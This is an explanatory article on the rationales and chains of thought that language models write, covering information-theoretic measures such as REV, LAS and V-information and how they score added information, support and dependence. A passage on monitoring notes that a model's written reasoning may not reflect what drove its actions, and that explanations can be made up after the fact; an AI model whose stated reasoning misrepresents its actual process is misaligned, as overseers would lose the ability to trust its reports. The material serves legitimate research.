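# Whether the rationales language models write add information and justify their answers

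## Rationales, answers and four questions to ask of them

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can answer questions, translate, summarise and do other language tasks. The user's input is called the prompt. Many models write out reasons for their answers, sometimes because the prompt asks for them and sometimes because developers have trained the model to give them unasked. These written reasons are called a rationale, which may be anywhere from one sentence to many pages long.

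In one early study, *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to explain the right answers to everyday questions, then trained a language model to write similar explanations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to write rationales by prompting alone. Their prompt gave a few questions with step-by-step solutions and answers, then a new question, which the model answered in the same format. If a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 before giving the answer, 9. A step-by-step rationale written before the answer is called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write such chains by default. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International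 AI Safety Report 2026*, note that these models need more computing power at the time of use because they generate the intermediate steps.

A rationale can also be a highlight, where the program marks the input words that bear on its decision. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that highlights are inadequate when the answer depends on knowledge from outside the input. One of their examples is the question of what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", which depends on knowing that a meal with friends usually means a good time. A free-text rationale can state this, but no selection of words from the question can.

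Research on rationales often uses three kinds of task. The first is commonsense multiple choice, for which the usual dataset is CommonsenseQA (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018). Crowdworkers wrote its everyday questions, each with five options and one right answer. For example, the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "on a bridge". The second is natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing and the second describes a mother playing with her daughter, the label is "neutral", because the first could be true without the second. The third is school mathematics, for which researchers mostly use GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems released with *Training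 Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. A gold label is the answer that a dataset counts as correct.

### Before the answer or after it

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from the prompt and everything it has written so far. A rationale can therefore influence the answer only if the model writes it first, because it is then part of the input from which the model calculates the answer.

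Rajani and colleagues call the first order "reasoning" and the second "rationalization". In the first, a language model was given only the question and the options and wrote an explanation, which a second model then used to choose an answer. In the second, the language model's input also included an answer, followed by the word "because". *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) also has a model write rationales for the gold label, which is the answer that the dataset's makers supplied. Such rationales cannot describe how the model reached its answer, since it was given the answer instead of choosing one. Anyone who uses a set of rationales needs to know which order produced them.

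A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference. It describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then makes each line fit, for example by saying that sugar is white but looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning system goes through the lines first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The two systems differ in more than the order of their output, so the example proves little about the effect of order alone. It does show how an answer already given can distort the explanation that follows. The reasoning system's explanation is better but still flawed. At one point it favours the pencil and the candle because being high up or drowned has little to do with how they are made,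 which supports neither answer.

Putting the rationale first does not guarantee that the answer comes from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' objection that it is odd to explain an answer before deciding on it, so a model that writes its rationale first may have to settle on an answer implicitly before it starts. This objection is probably stronger for some tasks than for others. In the apple problem, the written steps are the working, and it is hard to see how else the model would get 9. In contrast, a CommonsenseQA question asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and one option is "populated areas". Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model may be able to pick this option from the association between "people" and "populated areas", with no intermediate steps. A chain of thought for that question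 could easily be defending a choice the model had already made.

### The four questions

A reader can ask four questions about a rationale. Does it add anything new? Does it support the model's answer? Is it valid, and are its premises true? Did the model's answer depend on it?

New information is content that helps a particular reader predict or understand the answer, beyond some starting point. Any claim about new information has to specify both the reader and the starting point, because a fact that is new to a child may be familiar to a cook. A vacuous rationale adds the least, since it only restates the question and answer as a sentence. Chen and colleagues use such sentences as the baseline for measuring other rationales.

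A rationale supports an answer if it points to that answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a model wrongly answers that the mushrooms go in the pantry, its rationale may still support that answer and even contain facts that the reader did not know.

A rationale is valid if each step follows from the question, from earlier steps or from background facts the reader accepts. It is sound if its premises are also true. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) make finer distinctions. They ask whether a step is true to the information in the question, whether it follows logically, and whether the earlier steps have prepared for it. A solution that continues "Next, we add 42 to 16" when no 42 has appeared fails the last of these checks, even if a reader could work out where the 42 came from. Of these properties, only soundness bears directly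 on correctness. If a rationale is sound and supports its answer, the answer must be right, at least where the steps are strict deductions, as in arithmetic. The converse does not hold, since many bad arguments have true conclusions.

Dependence means that changing the rationale would change the model's answer. It is one part of faithfulness, which means that the rationale describes the process that produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier find that "faithfulness" most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, and only sometimes an accurate account of the model's internal process. They classify the second meaning under coherence, their name for the check that the stray 42 fails, because they consider a final answer unfaithful if the earlier steps don't support it. That seems to assume too much, since a chain of thought may support its answer at every step and still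 have had no influence on it. Nwadike and colleagues call a rationale faithful when it reflects what the model relied on and valid when its steps are correct, so it can be either without the other.

Researchers use "plausibility" to mean how convincing a rationale is. This is separate from all four questions, and a fluent rationale can be quite plausible while failing on any of them.

### One question and five rationales

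One commonsense question in Chen and colleagues' paper is where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh. ("Personal" presumably means only that somebody owns them.) The gold label is "refrigerator". Suppose the model gives this answer, and the reader is an adult who knows what a refrigerator is but has never bought a mushroom. The reader starts with only the question and the answer. Of the five rationales below, the restatement is Chen and colleagues' own example of a vacuous rationale, and the other four are invented.

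| Name | Rationale | What it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Fresh mushrooms spoil quickly at room temperature. Cold slows spoilage, and the inside of a refrigerator is cold. So mushrooms stay fresh longer in a refrigerator. | Nothing, provided that the model's answer depended on it |
| Restatement | Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. | New information |
| Paper bag | Fresh mushrooms give off moisture, and trapped moisture spoils them. Paper lets moisture out and plastic does not. So mushrooms keep better in a paper bag than in a sealed plastic one. | Support |
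| Darkness | Light is what makes mushrooms spoil. The inside of a closed refrigerator is dark. So mushrooms stay fresh in a closed refrigerator. | Truth |
| Cold, as an afterthought | Fresh mushrooms spoil quickly at room temperature. Cold slows spoilage, and the inside of a refrigerator is cold. So mushrooms stay fresh longer in a refrigerator. | Dependence |

The premises of the cold rationale are true. Fresh mushrooms are among the most perishable foods, according to the newspaper Daily Herald. *How to store mushrooms*, a guide in the magazine Homes & Gardens, lists them among the produce to keep in the refrigerator rather than in the pantry or on the counter. The reader learns the reason for the answer from the rationale.

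The reader learns nothing from the restatement, yet it does well on the other counts. It points to the refrigerator and contains no step that could go wrong. The answer may even depend on it completely. If the model writes this sentence first and then copies the last word as its answer, changing that word would change the answer. Researchers call this answer leakage, which means that the rationale gives the answer away, so a reader or the model itself can copy it without using any reason.

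The paper-bag rationale is good kitchen advice but seems to belong to another question. Someone who saw it without the answer would guess "paper bag". New information has to help with the answer, so this text adds information only in the loose sense that the reader learns something about mushrooms. The answer may still depend on the rationale. Without it, the model might have answered "pantry", and the mention of moisture and spoilage might have tipped it towards the refrigerator. Even then, the rationale would not describe how the model reached its answer.

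The darkness rationale is logically valid. If light caused spoilage, a dark refrigerator would prevent it, and so would a dark pantry, which Homes & Gardens advises against. The rationale gives the reader a reason that helps to predict the answer, but the reason is false. Replacing it with a true but irrelevant premise, such as that refrigerators run on electricity, would make the rationale invalid instead.

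The last rationale has the same wording as the first, but here the model gave its answer first and added the explanation afterwards. It could also have written the explanation first and been bound to answer "refrigerator" whatever the explanation contained. **A reader cannot determine the fourth property from the text alone**, because it concerns what the model would have answered if the text had been different. Finding that out requires changing the text and running the model again. An explanation written before the answer may or may not have influenced it, but one written afterwards cannot have. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote a warning from the developers of one explanation-writing model that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

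### What people use rationales for

The simplest use of a rationale is to check an answer. A person who does not know where to store mushrooms cannot easily check the single word "refrigerator", but can compare a claim about cold and spoilage with a cookbook. The first three properties matter most for this purpose. If the argument is sound and supports the answer, it matters little to the cook, or to a student who wants to learn the method, whether the model used that argument to reach the answer.

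Wei and colleagues present the chain of thought as a way to observe a model's behaviour and debug it by finding where the reasoning went wrong, though they add that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remains an open question. Correcting a mistaken step helps a developer only if the answer depended on that step.

Developers also train models on rationales. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's output, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning text from its model R1 in this way. Other developers score a model's rationales and reward the better ones. Errors can enter the training along with good reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to recognise correct solutions, and labelled a training solution correct whenever its final answer was. They acknowledge that some solutions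 reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and these were labelled correct too. Validity and truth matter most when rationales are used for training. Whether the answer depended on the rationale matters less, because the new model learns from the text however it was produced.

Finally, people read rationales to monitor models, especially models that act on their own by running programs or sending messages. An overseer may look through the chain of thought for signs that the model is about to do something unauthorised. This use relies most on dependence, the property that reading alone cannot establish. If the model's actions do not depend on its written reasoning, a harmless chain of thought is no evidence that it will act harmlessly. Nwadike and colleagues note that when a model works through software tools, an observer can also replay the log of its tool calls and compare what the model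 wrote with what it did.

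## New information: compared with what, and for whom

Whether a rationale adds anything new is hard to measure, and the standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, gives an answer that seems absurd. Its basic quantity is entropy, H(Y), the average uncertainty about an unknown Y. If Y is the right option out of four equally likely ones, its entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the standard definition of mutual information, I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R), which is how much learning the rationale R reduces uncertainty about Y. For a reader who already has the question X, the relevant quantity is I(Y;R|X), the further reduction from learning R.

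Let Y be the correct answer, and let a model write the rationale R from X without seeing Y. R may also depend on random choices the model makes as it writes, but these are unrelated to Y. R and Y are therefore independent given X, and I(Y;R|X) = 0. The rationale adds no Shannon information about the correct answer, however long it is. Xu and Yu (2026) state this result for chains of thought in *Probe Before You Preach*. The proof in *ResidualAuth* (2026), a paper on how AI agents track their permissions, also covers a model's reflection on its draft and any number of repeated samples. The result follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y.

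In Xu and Yu's example, zero is the right figure. A student evaluates (−2)² as −4. The student may have read the expression as −(2²) or multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes produce −4, so a model that has only the question and the student's answer cannot tell which mistake the student made, no matter how long it reasons. Asking the student for (−3)² would help, since the two mistakes then lead to −9 and −6.

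The question 17 × 24, by contrast, fixes its answer, so H(Y|X) is zero before anyone writes any working. Shannon's theory in effect assumes a reader who sees every consequence of the question at once. For a commonsense question, it assumes a reader who already knows how right answers relate to questions, including that cold slows spoilage. No rationale could help such a reader, but most people are not like this. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) list the problem among three apparent paradoxes of information theory in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned superhuman strategies from the rules alone.

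The zero applies only to information about the correct answer. R can still add information about the model's own answer, because the model writes that answer after R and may calculate it partly from R. Suppose a model sometimes writes about cold and answers "refrigerator", and at other times writes about ventilation and answers "pantry". A reader needs the rationale as well as the question to predict which answer the model will give. The zero also doesn't apply to rationales that a model writes after seeing the gold label, since these can carry Shannon information about the correct answer, if only by repeating it.

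### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) resolves the puzzle by measuring information for a reader with limited computing power. One of its examples is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high Shannon information about the opponent's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a real reader learns almost nothing from them until someone decrypts them.

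Formally, a class of readers is a set V of functions, called a predictive family. Each function f takes a text x, or no text at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible y. A reader must also be free to ignore the text, so extra text can never make the best reader in the class worse. The uncertainty that remains after reading is the average penalty of the best reader:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest value of E[−log f[x](y)] that any f in V can reach

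The penalty −log f[x](y) is zero for a reader who gave the true y a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. V-information is the reduction in penalty that the text makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information again.

A rationale usually comes on top of something the reader already has, so the measure needs a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied one for a different purpose, which was finding out what the internal layers of a language model encode about grammar. Their conditional V-information is

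I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R,B)

where B is whatever the reader has before R arrives. It may look simpler to score R alone, score B alone and subtract. Hewitt and colleagues explain why this goes wrong. R may contain exactly what B lacks and nothing else, in which case R alone does worse than B alone and the difference is negative. "Multiply by the tens first, then by the units" is useless to someone who has not seen the sum. Next to the sum it may be just what the reader needs.

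Take a class of readers who can add but cannot multiply, and give them 17 × 24 with four options. On the question alone, their best strategy is to give each option a probability of 0.25, for a penalty of 2 bits. Now add the working: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. If they then give 408 a probability of 0.97, the penalty drops to about 0.04 bits, so the working contains about 1.96 bits of usable information for them. The Shannon figure is still zero. (The probabilities are invented.)

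Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more cautiously says that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so it does not violate the inequality. The disagreement is mostly about words. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, but V-information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

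A rationale's score under this definition describes the best reader in the class, who may not match any actual reader. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives a case in which two systems share a predictive family and have the same one bit of V-information available, yet one never errs and the other is wrong half the time. A high score therefore means that some reader in the class could benefit from the text.

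The other consequence is that the result depends on how able the readers are. As the class grows towards all possible functions, the usable information in a worked sum must shrink towards Shannon's zero, because the readers can do the sum themselves. Similarly, when researchers use a language model as a stand-in for readers, any rationale will add little if the model can already answer the question, so a rationale may score lower when they switch to a stronger model.

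Finzi and colleagues take a similar approach to training data. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Because it doesn't depend on a particular task, it suits rationales used for training better than rationales that explain one answer to one reader.

### Three starting points

The most obvious baseline is the question alone. It fits a reader who does not know the answer and hopes to work it out with the rationale's help. *RORA* (2024), which presents a method for scoring rationales, points out that a bad rationale can score very high against this baseline by restating the answer, a problem called answer leakage. For example, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" would score about as well as an explanation of cold and spoilage.

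A second baseline is the question together with the answer. It fits a reader who has the answer and wants to know why it is right, as people reading an explanation usually do. Against this baseline, a rationale that only restates the answer adds nothing, as it should. But a reader who has the answer can already predict it perfectly, so measures based on predicting the answer cannot detect what any rationale adds. The reader is still uncertain about the reasons, and that uncertainty is much harder to quantify.

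The baseline should also include what the reader already knows. Researchers could in principle put a cook's knowledge into B, or take V to be a class of cooks, but in practice they train one evaluator model on one dataset and use its knowledge to represent every reader's.

*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) measures how much easier a chain of thought is to predict when a model has the question than when it doesn't. If the question helps a lot, the chain takes most of its content from the question and adds little. Chains for commonsense tasks drew most on the question, and chains of thought improved performance more where they added something beyond it. The measure does not take the answer into account, so an irrelevant digression would also count as added content.

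### How REV works

Chen and colleagues designed REV (Rationale Evaluation with conditional V-information) to measure what a rationale adds beyond the question and answer. The calculation has three steps.

The first step is to turn the question and an answer y into a single sentence, the vacuous rationale b. For commonsense questions, a language model trained on such conversions writes this sentence. For natural language inference, a template joins the premise and hypothesis with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to", and another model paraphrases the result so that the evaluators cannot simply learn the template.

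Next they train two evaluator models, both starting from the language model T5 Large. One of them, g′, reads b and learns to produce the gold label. The other, g, reads a human-written rationale as well as b and learns to produce the same label. Finally, they give the trained evaluators a new rationale r with its own b, and compare the probabilities that the two assign to y:

REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y)

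Here y is the answer that r accompanies, whether or not it is correct.

As an invented example, suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.40 when it reads the vacuous sentence about mushrooms. If the explanation about cold raises this to 0.80, its score is ln 0.80 − ln 0.40 = +0.69. A restatement that leaves the probability at 0.40 scores 0. If the advice about paper bags lowers the probability to 0.10, its score is −1.39. The average of the three scores is −0.23, so one rationale that points to a different answer can outweigh a good one. The highest possible score here is 0.92, for a probability of 1, and this maximum depends only on the probability g′ gives the answer without the rationale.

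Chen and colleagues scored four datasets with human-written rationales. ECQA and CoS-E both explain answers to CommonsenseQA questions, and Rajani and colleagues gathered CoS-E from crowdworkers. QuaRTz has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another, and each rationale states the relationship in general terms. e-SNLI contains explanations for natural language inference. Chen and colleagues also trained T5 Large to write rationales after seeing the gold label, after giving its own answer, or before giving its own answer.

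| Dataset | Human-written, gold label | Model-written, gold label | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The low figures for e-SNLI make sense, since most of its rationales follow a template such as "A implies B" and give no reason. The CoS-E row also fits what researchers knew about that dataset. One of its human-written rationales, for why somebody kept a fire extinguisher in a chemistry lab, reads "mixtures mixing fruitsa", so it is not surprising that a model could do better. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because each dataset has its own pair of evaluators and its own ceiling.

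Rationales that came before the answer scored lowest on all four datasets. This is weak evidence against reasoning first, because in that condition Chen and colleagues picked the listed option most likely to follow the rationale instead of letting the model write its answer freely. They expected this to make the answer fit the rationale less closely. On ECQA, REV ranked the four kinds of rationale in the same order as crowdworkers, while the accuracy-based metrics LAS and RQ gave high scores even to vacuous rationales.

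Chen and colleagues also scored chains of thought that two larger models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote for CommonsenseQA. The average score was 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. Within each model, the scores for right and wrong answers had similar distributions, and most were positive. They conclude that the chains supported whatever answer the model gave without making it more likely to be right. They suggest this partly explains why chains of thought had improved accuracy so little on this dataset.

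### What a REV score can hide

Chen and colleagues accept that REV gives higher scores to rationales that add information in support of a wrong answer, and they recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy. That seems fair, since a reader who wants to understand a mistake needs information about the wrong answer too.

A more serious problem is that the metric doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. In one test, Chen and colleagues added noise to a model's input until its answers got worse. The model was asked what is likely to happen after a whole day of housework, for which the gold label was "get tired". With the noise added, it answered "backache" and defined it as an inability to walk straight ahead or straight back. This rationale scored 1.33, almost the same as the 1.36 for the rationale the model wrote without noise, even though it would teach the reader something false.

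Scores also vary with the evaluator. When Chen and colleagues replaced T5 Large with T5 Base, BART Large or GPT-2 Large, the scores changed but the ranking of the four kinds of ECQA rationale did not. The ranking is therefore fairly solid, but a score such as 0.79 means little unless the evaluator is named. The evaluators are also trained on human-written rationales, so poor rationales in a dataset produce a poor evaluator.

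The most basic problem is that b already contains the answer. A competent reader who sees "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" should be nearly certain that the answer is "refrigerator", so no rationale could raise that answer's probability much. *RORA* also makes this objection, noting that leakage in b pushes H_V(Y|B) towards zero.

The published scores imply that g′ was far from certain of the gold label, even though it read a sentence built from that label. A probability cannot exceed 1, so log g is never above zero, and the average REV score cannot exceed the average penalty of g′. On QuaRTz, human-written rationales scored 1.39 on average. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities g′ gave the gold labels was at most 0.25. For ECQA it was at most 0.45. One ECQA question asks how a dog is likely to communicate with another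 dog, and the human rationale for "bark" scored 2.11, so g′ gave "bark" a probability of at most 0.12.

A likely explanation is that b does not mark which of its words are the answer. The evaluator g′ receives neither the original question nor the options, so its input does not show whether the question was about barking, communicating or dogs. A rationale that repeats the word "bark" can settle this without giving any reason for the answer. Some of the room for new information under REV therefore seems to exist because the evaluator has difficulty identifying the answer in b.

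The paper's appendices contain a partial reply. For 250 gold labels, Chen and colleagues used a database of general statements to find sentences that mention the label but have little or nothing to do with the question. Mentioning the answer is evidently not enough to score well, since these sentences averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human-written rationales. One of them, "Bark is covering", scored −4.37.

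Other examples in the appendices point the opposite way. One CoS-E question asks what people might do plenty of when they get together with friends to watch a film. The model's rationale just repeats the question with "fun" in the blank, but it scored 1.47. The undisturbed model's rationale about housework, which scored 1.36, also just repeats that someone who does housework all day is likely to get tired. Both should have REV scores of about zero. "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 as a reason for putting a car in the driveway, just below the human-written rationale's 0.48.

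REV is therefore best understood as a measure of how much a rationale helps T5 pick out the answer from a sentence that contains it. New reasons help, but repetition in slightly different words can too. Chen and colleagues tried only one way of building b and left others to future work. *RORA* instead proposes identifying the part of a rationale that leaks the answer and making the evaluator unlearn it, so that only the rest counts toward the score.

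### Information step by step

A score for a whole rationale does not show which steps contribute, and reasoning models can write hundreds of them. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) applies conditional V-information to each step. The baseline is the steps before it, and the target is the model's own answer. A step's informativeness is the log-probability that an evaluator assigns to that answer with the step included, minus the log-probability without it. The rationale receives the score of its least informative step.

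To test this, Prasad and colleagues inserted useless steps into chains from Entailment Bank, a dataset of multi-step deductions. They measured how well the scores separated damaged chains from intact ones, using Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. Informativeness reached 0.68 for paraphrases of an earlier step, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier metric, and 0.67 for irrelevant sentences, compared with 0.54. For word-for-word repetition it reached only 0.66, while older metrics that measure repetition directly reached 0.83.

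Even good chains can contain steps with no measured gain. Of the human-written chains, 72.7% had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of the damaged ones. The figure for human-written chains rose to 92.0% when Prasad and colleagues counted three consecutive steps as a unit. A step that prepares for a later one may not make the answer more predictable by itself, so a low score for a single step is weak evidence that the step is useless.

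Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use the correct answer as the target instead. They train a "supervisor" model to predict it from the chain so far, and define a step's information gain as how much that step improves the supervisor's predictions. They reason that a correct step should make the right answer easier to predict and a wrong one should not.

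In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received two numbers x and y below 100,000 and had to compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The model got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.03. In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote solutions to GSM8K problems in which every multiplication was wrong. The gain was 0.03 for multiplication steps and about 1 each for addition, subtraction and division. A rival method, which predicts whether the final answer will be right, identified subtraction as faulty too. The subtractions were correct, but they occurred only in solutions that also had a faulty multiplication.

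Results on natural errors were less clear. PRM800K is a set of solutions to harder mathematics problems in which people labelled each step. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for wrong steps and −0.011 for neutral steps, so harmless steps that made no progress scored lower than mistakes. On a balanced sample of correct and wrong steps, the method caught 84% of the wrong ones but also flagged 37% of the correct ones. The method is useful for finding the kind of operation a model tends to get wrong, but too unreliable for deciding whether a particular step is wrong.

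Ton and colleagues write the gain as Shannon's conditional mutual information, which brings the puzzle back. Their chain so far includes the question, and in an arithmetic problem the question determines the answer, so the exact Shannon gain is zero at every step, right or wrong. They measured positive gains because the supervisor cannot do all the sums itself. They are in effect estimating V-information, and with a better supervisor, a correct step could appear to add nothing.

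They also argue that the method suits reasoning models, which explore and backtrack, because a detour should add no information and the return to a good path should add information again. Their evidence comes from PRM800K, whose solutions are from a version of GPT-4, so it does not test this on long exploratory traces. The argument is also doubtful when the reader can see that a detour is a dead end, because ruling out an answer can be informative. For example, if a reader thinks a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean are equally likely answers to a riddle, a passage that rules out the pencil removes about 0.58 bits of uncertainty.

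More recent work deals with long traces. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, divide the information that the earlier steps and the current step hold about the final answer into four parts. Information can be unique to the earlier steps, unique to the current step, redundant (contained in both), or synergistic (available only from the two together). If the answer is 3x + 2y, and one step computes 3x and the next 2y, the answer can be determined only from both steps. Synergy accounts for the preparatory steps that show no information gain in Prasad and colleagues' chains. Ordinary information gain adds a step's unique and synergistic parts together, so the synergy is counted toward whichever step comes last.

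Their repetition index for a step is its redundant part minus a constant (at least 1) times the larger of its unique and synergistic parts. A step counts as repetitive if the result is positive. On PRMBench, a dataset with labelled redundant steps, the index was over 10 percentage points more accurate than information gain or comparing embeddings of the steps' wording (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

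Halder and colleagues then counted repetitive steps in solutions to GSM8K problems. Across problems, the rank correlation between this count and the length of the trace was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Longer traces have more steps to count, which probably explains part of the correlation. When they fine-tuned a smaller model on less repetitive traces, it reasoned more efficiently and kept most of its accuracy.

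A redundant step can still be useful. Recalculating an earlier result adds no information about the answer if the result was right, but it gives a cautious reader more reason to trust the result. The estimates are also coarse because Halder and colleagues first sort the embeddings into a limited number of groups. Two steps in the same group count as identical, even if one corrects a mistake in the other.

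Some current work on reasoning models omits the baseline. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls a chain of thought sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the model's answer. It measures this as H_q(A|C), the entropy of the answer A for an outside model q that reads only the chain C. Using an outside model means that the model that wrote the chain doesn't also assess its clarity. But the measure doesn't subtract what q could have worked out from the question, and a chain that ends with "so the answer is 9" would score very well whatever came before it. Sufficiency is therefore closer to support than to new information. As Jia and colleagues note, it also does not imply that the model relied on the chain.

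## Support: whether the rationale points to the answer given

A rationale can support a wrong answer if it points to the answer the model gave, and it can fail to support a right one. For example, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a CoS-E question about when people buy more products. The right answer is "economic boom", but the crowdworker's entire explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options.

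They also quote a model's explanation of why marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to exhaustion: "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This is answer leakage, but the sentence still points clearly to the answer. A measure of support will therefore give high scores to rationales that leak the answer unless its designers prevent this, and much of the research on support is about how to prevent it.

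### Simulatability

The usual way to measure support is to see whether a second reader, called a simulator, can predict the model's answer. The simulator may be a person or another model. It predicts the answer from the question alone and then from the question and the rationale together, and the gain in accuracy is the score:

gain = Acc(ŷ | x, r) − Acc(ŷ | x)

Here x is the question, r is the rationale, ŷ is the model's answer, and Acc is the share of items on which the simulator predicts correctly. The subtraction matters because a simulator can often guess the model's answer without the rationale.

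Wiegreffe and colleagues use a variant called Rationale Quality (RQ), in which the simulator predicts the gold label y* instead:

RQ = Acc(y* | x, r) − Acc(y* | x)

They did this because they were adding noise to models, and no simulator could predict the answers of very noisy models. On one version of CoS-E, human-written rationales scored 21.26 points, rationales that a T5 model wrote together with its answer scored −6.21, and rationales from a T5 model that wrote only rationales scored −12.11. One of the researchers scored 60 items from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5% of them.

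RQ mixes support with correctness, so the negative scores do not prove that the rationales failed to support the models' answers. If a model answers wrongly and defends its answer well, the rationale draws the simulator away from the gold label and RQ falls. In one item from Chen and colleagues, a model answered that the place likely to have more than one desk drawer was a "desk", but its rationale said "office". The item scored −1 when the simulator had to predict the model's answer, but +1 on RQ, which uses the gold label.

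### Adjusting for leakage

Hase and colleagues' metric, Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS), keeps the model's own answer as the target. They train a T5 simulator on the model's answers and randomly hide either the question or the rationale during training, so that it learns to predict from either one or from both. An item counts as leaking if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the rationale alone. They then average the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items:

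LAS₀ = average gain over the items that do not leak

LAS₁ = average gain over the items that leak

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose that 80 of 100 items leak (the numbers are invented):

| Items | Number | Right without the rationale | Right with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | 35 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 11 | 5 points |
| All | 100 | 58 | 87 | 29 points |

The raw gain is 29 points, but LAS is (35 + 5) / 2 = 20, because it gives the 20 items that do not leak as much total weight as the other 80.

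The adjustment can reverse which explanations score higher. On CommonsenseQA, one model explained each answer after giving it, and its explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for human-written explanations. But the model's LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human-written explanations. The best model, which wrote an explanation for every option before choosing one, scored 10.3.

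Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that about 85% of the human-written explanations in CoS-E leak, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI. But such high rates make LAS unstable. If 97 of 100 items leak, a single change among the other three moves the score by about 17 points, and if every item leaks, the score cannot be computed.

The test for leakage is also rough. When three of the researchers acted as the simulator on 600 items, they could predict the answer from the explanation alone on 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as non-leaking. The test can also class a non-leaking explanation as leaking, because a lucky guess by T5 among three options counts as leakage.

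LAS gives leaking items less weight but still counts their gains from leakage. If a set of restatements gained 40 points on leaking items and none on the others, its LAS would be 20, the same as in the example above.

### Why a restatement scores well

Chen and colleagues found that vacuous rationales score well on LAS and RQ. *RORA* repeats the comparison on ECQA and reports the scores. It also tests the sentence "The answer is X", alone and at the end of a human-written rationale. Scores can be compared only within a column because the metrics use different scales.

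| Rationale | RQ | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human-written, plus "The answer is X" | 0.432 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Vacuous | 0.402 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| "The answer is X" alone | 0.432 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

LAS ranks the bare answer highest and the human-written rationale lowest, while RQ scores all four about the same. Both metrics record only whether the simulator was right, and it can be right by copying the answer. REV does much better here, although the same paper reports a score of 0.436 for a rationale that only repeats the question.

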